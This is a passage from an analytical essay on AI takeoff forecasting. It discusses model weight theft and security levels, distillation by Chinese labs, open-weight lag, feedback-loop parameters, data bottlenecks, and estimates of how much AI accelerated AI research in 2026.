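The theft keeps DeepCent close until April, and then the gap widens again. The gap is larger than the last column suggests, because each speed-up compares a company with its own pace without AI, and DeepCent has fewer chips to begin with. By August DeepCent is about two months behind, down from six before the theft. But OpenBrain is then making about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress every month, so a two-month lag could equal as much as four years of progress at the old pace.

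### How well companies protect their weights

RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, defined five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level should stop a stronger kind of attacker:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 |
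| 3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion |

Dean counts a company as having reached a security level if it would stop an attacker of that level 95% of the time over two months. He forecast that the leading American company would reach level 3 by December 2026 and level 5 a year later. In the scenario, a level 5 attacker therefore faces roughly level 3 defenses and would be expected to succeed.

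The forecast was close, though slightly optimistic. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* summarizes a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that security reviews put both companies at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, told the newspaper that the companies had not fully reached even level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report. But Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against nation-state hackers using advanced methods, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

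At a November 2024 workshop of security specialists, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most, so the result is better evidence of their concern than of how likely a theft is.

The scenario is less convincing when it has OpenBrain detect the theft at once. Ten participants in a later poll gave only a 47% average chance that the US government would learn of such a theft within a month. Dean put the chance somewhat higher because officials in the scenario are already paying close attention. If nobody noticed the theft, the leader would not respond by tightening its security or racing harder, and the thief could come back for the next model.

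### Leaks and distillation so far

No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from the fall of 2026, Alper says that few cases of stolen weights are known. The story covers letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, asked five American AI companies to disclose any known theft attempts. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a theft and might not know of one, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

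The best-known leak was in 2023. That February, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.5×10^23 FLOP at about six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, took about 36 times as much. The leak gave outsiders a useful model but gave no leading company anything it lacked.

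Stanford researchers soon showed that others could build on such weights cheaply. For less than $600, they trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to make a chatbot called Alpaca.

American companies say that Chinese competitors now do this on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

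| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, coordinating tools |

By comparison, DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in its whole reinforcement learning run. MiniMax's exchanges came to about two and a half times that number, and DeepSeek's exchanges to about 3% of it. A model can learn more from an exchange with a stronger model than from one of its own attempts, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

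Just Security, a journal on law and security, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to the House's select committee on China. In September 2026, American security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint warning. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) says the agencies claim these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in making such accusations because they compete with these companies, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports. None of the accusers has shown how much the outputs improved the Chinese models.

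Unlike theft, distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, and the most advanced AI in a takeoff might never be among them. Anthropic kept Mythos to itself for months, and in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. A rival that relied on distillation would always be copying a model the leader had already surpassed.

### How far behind the copies are

By Epoch AI's 2026 measure, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so four months equals about a twofold difference. The comparison covers only released models, so open-weight models are further behind the ones leading companies use internally.

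The lag varies with the task. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China argues that one can no longer assume a six-month Chinese lag in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example is an open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. In September an American developer found that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the example fits Epoch AI's estimate better than a sudden change.

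If the lag stayed at four months, followers would take part in all but the very fastest takeoffs. Lifland's median for the time from AC to ASI is two years, so anyone with enough chips could run automated coders about a sixth of the way through that period. But this depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights. The House report notes that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

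### What a copy does to the speed of takeoff

A rival that copies the leader's model catches up with the leader. This matters a great deal for security, because more groups have dangerous AI and more of them must agree before anyone can slow down. But copying does not itself improve the world's best AI, so it changes a takeoff forecast only if the copy adds to the research that does, or if the leader starts to behave differently.

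The copy could add to research because more of the world's chips would be running frontier-level AI researchers. In the scenario, DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain, so it can run about half as many copies of Agent-2, which raises the world total by 50%. With a parallelization penalty *λ* of 0.5, the gain in research effort is:

1.5^0.5 ≈ 1.22

Research effort rises by about 22% if the number of researchers and experiment compute both grow by half. The growth in compute is a reasonable assumption because the thief uses its own chips. If only the number of researchers grew, the increase in Davidson and Houlden's equation would be about 11%.

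If effort stayed 22% higher throughout, a software explosion that would have taken 12 months would take just under 10. The gain is smaller in ordinary conditions, where software provides about half of the yearly order of magnitude (OOM) of progress. In that case, 22% faster software research would add about 0.11 OOM in a year, or a little over a month of progress.

Even this gain requires the two groups to avoid repeating each other's experiments and to share their results. If half of DeepCent's experiments repeat OpenBrain's, the increase falls to 12%, and if all of them do, it falls to zero. A thief also has strong reason to keep its discoveries secret, and if neither group learns from the other, OpenBrain advances only as fast as it would have without the theft.

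Open weights come closer to meeting these conditions, because many people who use them publish what they find. In the scenario, OpenBrain has about a fifth of the world's compute by August 2027. If all the other chips ran equally good researchers and everyone shared everything, total research effort would be √5, or about 2.2, times OpenBrain's alone. Real open-weight models are months behind, and most of those chips serve customers, so the actual gain would be a small fraction of this.

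A modeler should add the effect of stolen, leaked and copied models only to models that don't already include it. The FTM has a single level of software for the whole world, so it already assumes that all developers share their discoveries. The AI Futures Model counts only one company's research, so it doesn't include this effect.

Rivalry could matter more, because it changes what the leader does with its own much larger resources. If a theft led OpenBrain to double its training compute, the gain would be 0.3 OOM, or three to four months of progress at the recent pace. Later in the scenario, the White House draws up plans to give OpenBrain the data centers of trailing American companies, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. This 2.5-fold increase, a smaller version of a national project, would equal about five months of progress.

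It is hard to find a real case that shows how large this effect is. Many people called the release of DeepSeek's reasoning model in early 2025 a "Sputnik moment", according to Just Security, and American spending on AI rose steeply afterwards. But spending was already rising steeply, and American companies were also competing with one another.

Testing less would speed up frontier progress only if the tests were delaying research. A company that already uses a new model internally loses no research time while it tests the model for release. It does lose time if it tests before internal use or pauses training after an incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A leading company that believed a rival was close behind might skip such a pause, gaining up to a month of progress for each month of frontier training it saved. Alper reports that President Trump has played down concerns about AI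 while stressing the need to stay ahead of China, so rivalry is already part of the argument against such restraint.

### Why a theft might not speed anything up

Stolen weights lose value quickly. At the recent pace, a model stolen today would be about half an order of magnitude behind after six months, and during a takeoff it could fall that far behind in weeks. The thief can slow this with cheap further training, as DeepSeek did for R1, but will eventually have to train or steal a better base model.

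It is disputed whether the thief could steal a second model. OpenBrain's security improves after the first theft, so another attempt would cost more and take longer to prepare. A follower only two or three months behind also has less to gain from it. But Dean expects only about a year to pass between level 3 and level 5, and 15 of the 27 workshop participants doubted that even a government budget of more than $100 billion could secure a whole AI project in under six months. Several generations of models could appear before the defenses were ready.

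The thief also needs chips and the skill to use them. With the same weights as the leader but half the compute for both researchers and experiments, it would do research about 70% as fast at a *λ* of 0.5. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. In the scenario, Agent-2 supplies most of the missing skill by tuning DeepCent's software. That may overestimate how quickly AI can adapt code to unfamiliar chips, since GPT-5.5's kernels were slower on average than PyTorch's even on Nvidia chips, which are the best documented. It becomes more plausible as models improve, because a stolen model could itself provide the expertise needed to run it efficiently.

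A theft could even slow frontier AI development if it led developers to tighten security. Rosen said that protecting weights from states would mean isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow AI development. A later RAND report explains that algorithmic ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's knowledge. Dean forecasts that the leading American company would cut the number of employees with access to its recent secrets from 2,000 to 100 during 2027. Before AI can do most of the research, such a cut would slow the leader far more than a thief's work could speed it up.

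Sabotage would also slow research. Dean expects American cyberattacks to reduce DeepCent's research speed-up by 40% by December 2027, and Chinese attacks to reduce OpenBrain's by 5%. Copying can also take customers from the company that paid for the original. According to the House report, Chinese developers offer models at prices American developers struggle to match. A leading developer with less revenue has less to spend on its next training run unless investors or a government make up the difference.

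## What the accelerants have in common and where they differ

A stolen model mostly helps a rival catch up, while a faster kernel helps whoever is already ahead. Before adding an accelerant to a takeoff model, a forecaster needs to know which part of the model it changes. The cases fall into five groups:

| What changes | Cases | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, once | Faster kernels, chips pooled into one run, chips bought during a pause | Brings later progress forward |
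| Growth of inputs | Rising spending, wartime mobilization | Raises the pace while the growth lasts |
| Length of the feedback loop | Further training of a base model, better scaffolds | Removes a delay that most models leave out anyway |
| Strength of the feedback | A new paradigm, shared learning, research that needs fewer chips | Decides whether each step is faster than the last |
| Number of groups near the frontier | Stolen, leaked and distilled models | Small, unless the groups share results or the leader reacts |

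Some accelerants belong in more than one group. A national project pools chips once but may also raise spending for years. A new paradigm could bring a one-time jump, strengthen the feedback and raise the limit on software progress that Davidson and Houlden assume in their Forethought paper.

### Why the strength of the feedback matters most

The AI Futures Model shows the difference between a one-time gain and stronger feedback. If only the AI's research taste improves, the pace depends on *m*, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and on *β*, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

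Doubling the speed of research takes 1/*m* doublings of software. Over that stretch, the growth rate of software changes by a factor of 2^((*m*−*β*)/*m*), so:

length of the next doubling / length of this one = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

The median values in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* give a ratio of 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.21. If *m* rises from 0.248 to 0.35, the ratio falls to about 0.93 and progress accelerates. The threshold for acceleration is *m* = 0.315, only 27% above the median.

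The table compares that change with one-time gains in effective compute. It assumes that the first doubling of research speed takes three months at the median values, and it ignores any upper limit on taste.

| Change to the model | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until research is 32 times as fast | Time until research is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 23 months | 80 months |
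| Effective compute doubles once | 1.21 | 18 months | 64 months |
| Effective compute rises fivefold once | 1.21 | 13 months | 47 months |
| *m* rises to 0.35 | 0.93 | 8 months | 14 months |

A company that starts at 20% chip utilization could gain at most a factor of five by reaching perfect utilization. That would save ten months on the way to 32-fold research, so one-time gains can matter a lot if takeoff needs only a few doublings. But each doubling would still take longer than the last, and the gap between the bottom two rows widens as the number of doublings grows. Better utilization would also allow more experiments, which would shorten every doubling by the same proportion and leave the ratio between successive doubling times at 1.21.

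Faster growth of inputs has an effect between these two. If compute grows at a steady rate in this simplified model, software eventually grows *m*/(*β* − *m*) times as fast as compute, or about 3.7 times as fast at the median values. Doubling the growth rate of compute would therefore eventually double the growth rate of software, but it would not make progress accelerate forever. Spending also cannot keep growing at 77% a year for long.

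Small changes in how AI learns could push *m* past the threshold. Suppose that doubling effective compute also doubles the number of copies a company can run, and that the copies pool what they learn. If each doubling of the copies improved their shared research taste by 5% more than the model assumes, *m* would reach *β*. Nobody has measured whether pooled experience improves research taste by 1%, 5% or 20%, and the size of this effect could matter more than any gain from better kernels.

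The sharp threshold depends partly on the form of the equation. Forethought's work on generation time includes an example in which each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Growth is then faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Shared learning might work like this, in which case progress would accelerate more gently than in a model with *m* above *β*.

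### Gains counted twice

Researchers usually cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they take the rise in AI capability, subtract what the extra training compute should have produced, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. Economists estimate technological progress the same way, as the growth that labor and capital do not explain. In AI, the remainder can include better data and further training as well as better algorithms.

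Effective compute includes the gain from a faster kernel however researchers count compute. The gain looks like algorithmic progress if they count the hours that chips run, and like more training compute if they count the arithmetic the chips perform.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress already include post-training enhancements, and others leave them out. Algorithms for the initial training run become about 3 times as efficient each year. For the whole process, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5 times and another of 10 times. A modeler who starts from the tenfold figure should add only gains that exceed the usual pace.

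Counting the same gains twice can shorten a forecast substantially. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, effective compute grows by about 1.65 orders of magnitude a year and crosses Davidson's gap of 4 orders of magnitude in about 2.4 years. Adding another half an order of magnitude a year for post-training enhancements, which the tenfold figure already includes, would wrongly cut this to under 1.9 years, a difference of about seven months.

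A forecaster can also mistake a one-time gain for a lasting trend. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo suspects that the catch-up in reinforcement learning explains why benchmark scores have risen faster since 2024. If so, extending the faster trend for ten years would count that one-time gain again every year.

### Gains that arrive together

Several accelerants depend on the same event, the automation of AI research. An AI that can replace a company's researchers could also write kernels, design better scaffolds, tune hundreds of small experiments and search for a new paradigm. The human-driven accelerants would also become more likely, because an AI that visibly does research gives investors a reason to spend, governments a reason to mobilize and rivals a reason to steal.

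Suppose a forecast includes five accelerants, each with a 20% chance of happening. If they are independent, there is a 33% chance that none happens and a 6% chance that at least three do. If one event with a 20% chance would cause all five, and none can happen without it, there is an 80% chance that none happens and a 20% chance that they all do. The average number of accelerants is one in both cases, but a very fast takeoff is much more likely in the second.

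The AI Futures Model includes some correlation of this kind. It links the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste, and some of its parameters strengthen automation both before and after coding is fully automated. Each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027. But the model has no terms for most of the accelerants, so it leaves out how they would affect one another.

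Accelerants that arrive together could also push progress past a threshold that none would cross alone. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI development as a network of feedback loops. In one loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In their model, a loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, and in the simplest cases progress accelerates on its own when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. They put the main loop at roughly 0.6, so other loops would have to contribute about 0.4.

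More efficient inference is one possible accelerant because it lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can make inference more efficient still. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

But a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe suggests that this loop is weak. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but gained almost nothing after the first few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but their returns fell much more slowly.

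Accelerants may also need the same chips. A company can't use all its chips for a giant training run while also testing a thousand paradigms and retraining its models on the experience of every copy. Adding up the separate gains therefore overstates what a company could do at once.

### Data and other brakes

Takeoff models omit factors that would slow takeoff as well as ones that would speed it up. The most important slowing factor is probably data, which the AI Futures Model assumes will keep pace with algorithms. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data bottlenecks could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and would then slow a software explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

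It describes two ways that data could slow the explosion. The first is a shortage of examples better than the best human work. Companies have improved their data by removing bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and building training environments from existing software, all of which draw on what people already know or have made. An AI that has surpassed human experts would have to make better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one, which takes scarce compute.

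A "paradigm tax" could slow research if AI invents a replacement for the transformer. Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of explanations, discussions and programs about it, but almost no such material would exist for the replacement. Current models need far more examples than people do, so the AI could fall below human level at research on its own invention until it had written a large and varied body of training material.

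This tax is largest for a new paradigm, the accelerant with the greatest potential. A new paradigm might strengthen the feedback enough for progress to accelerate, but the AI that discovers it would at first be worse at improving it than at improving the old one. The tax would disappear if AI built on the new paradigm could learn from as few examples as people need.

Forethought expects progress to keep accelerating because these obstacles would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each doubling takes 50% longer, a ratio of 0.93 between successive doubling times stays at 0.93. The author would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

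The argument depends on the obstacles staying the same size. If the extra delay grew by 10% with each doubling, the ratio would rise from 0.93 to about 1.03 and progress would slow down. This seems possible, because an AI far beyond human ability may find it harder to make useful new examples than one only slightly beyond it. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so the AI could set itself harder and harder problems and still learn from the results.

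Fixed compute threatens the feedback more than data does. Forethought considers a case where algorithmic progress is half as fast without growth in training compute. That would halve *r*, lowering Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt that progress would slow this much. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they knew they would soon have more chips. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

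Data about ordinary jobs would matter at the end of takeoff. An AI could become superhuman at research inside a data center without having seen how an insurance office works, and it would then not yet meet the standard of matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, an acceleration confined to tasks with easily checked answers is more likely than a general one.

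Forethought expects this delay to be short. A neural network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. An AI that discovered a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's could therefore learn new jobs from modest amounts of data. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience.

Companies might refuse to share such data because it protects them from competitors. An AI developer could offer to train a model that works only for the company that supplied the data, but learning would be slower than if companies pooled their data. The author guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year after the software explosion. This guess is much less certain than the argument about learning algorithms, because it depends on contracts, laws and employees who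 may not want to train their replacements.

Politics could slow the supply of chips too. At least 20 American data center projects were canceled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### How much AI was speeding up AI research in late 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic said that its AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal test scores and training data and interviewing its staff. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about METR's report, METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the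 speed-up. If 80% of the extra progress came from AI, then AI alone would have made the company about 1.8 times as fast.

METR found that more computing power did not explain the change. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started it, but METR thought none of them could explain why it lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He puts the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

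Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. The estimate covers only abilities that are easy to measure and relies partly on three internal models that are better than any released one. Among released models, Epoch AI's index shows steady progress since 2024 and no comparable jump.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the full report.

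METR's finding can be consistent with the conclusion Cunningham and colleagues reached in September, that the feedback loops were too weak for progress to accelerate on its own, because a company can double its pace and then stay at the new speed. Progress that accelerates on its own would keep speeding up even if compute and staff stopped growing. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as steeply around October 2025. A one-time gain would produce a single bend like that, although a year of noisy data could also hide a gradual acceleration.

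The September calculation also depends on how algorithmic progress is counted. It estimates that each point on Epoch AI's index raises research productivity by 9%, short of the 15% needed. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the requirement falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But the 9% estimate assumes engineers have become four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. If engineers' productivity has only doubled, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

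OpenAI's figures suggest that AI is still far from automating the whole research process. *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's November update, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference. Cunningham and colleagues had expected AI to be especially useful for making inference efficient, so a task may be hard to automate even when its results are quick to check.

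OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, with its median values, losing that much compute or staff would slow research by only 10 to 14%, so keeping the agents would be worth a speed-up of about 1.1 to 1.2 times. If research were proportional to compute or staff, the same answers would imply 1.4 to 1.7 times. Both ranges are below METR's central estimate for Anthropic, though the second overlaps the lower end of METR's range. The companies may differ, and researchers may misjudge how much the agents help them.
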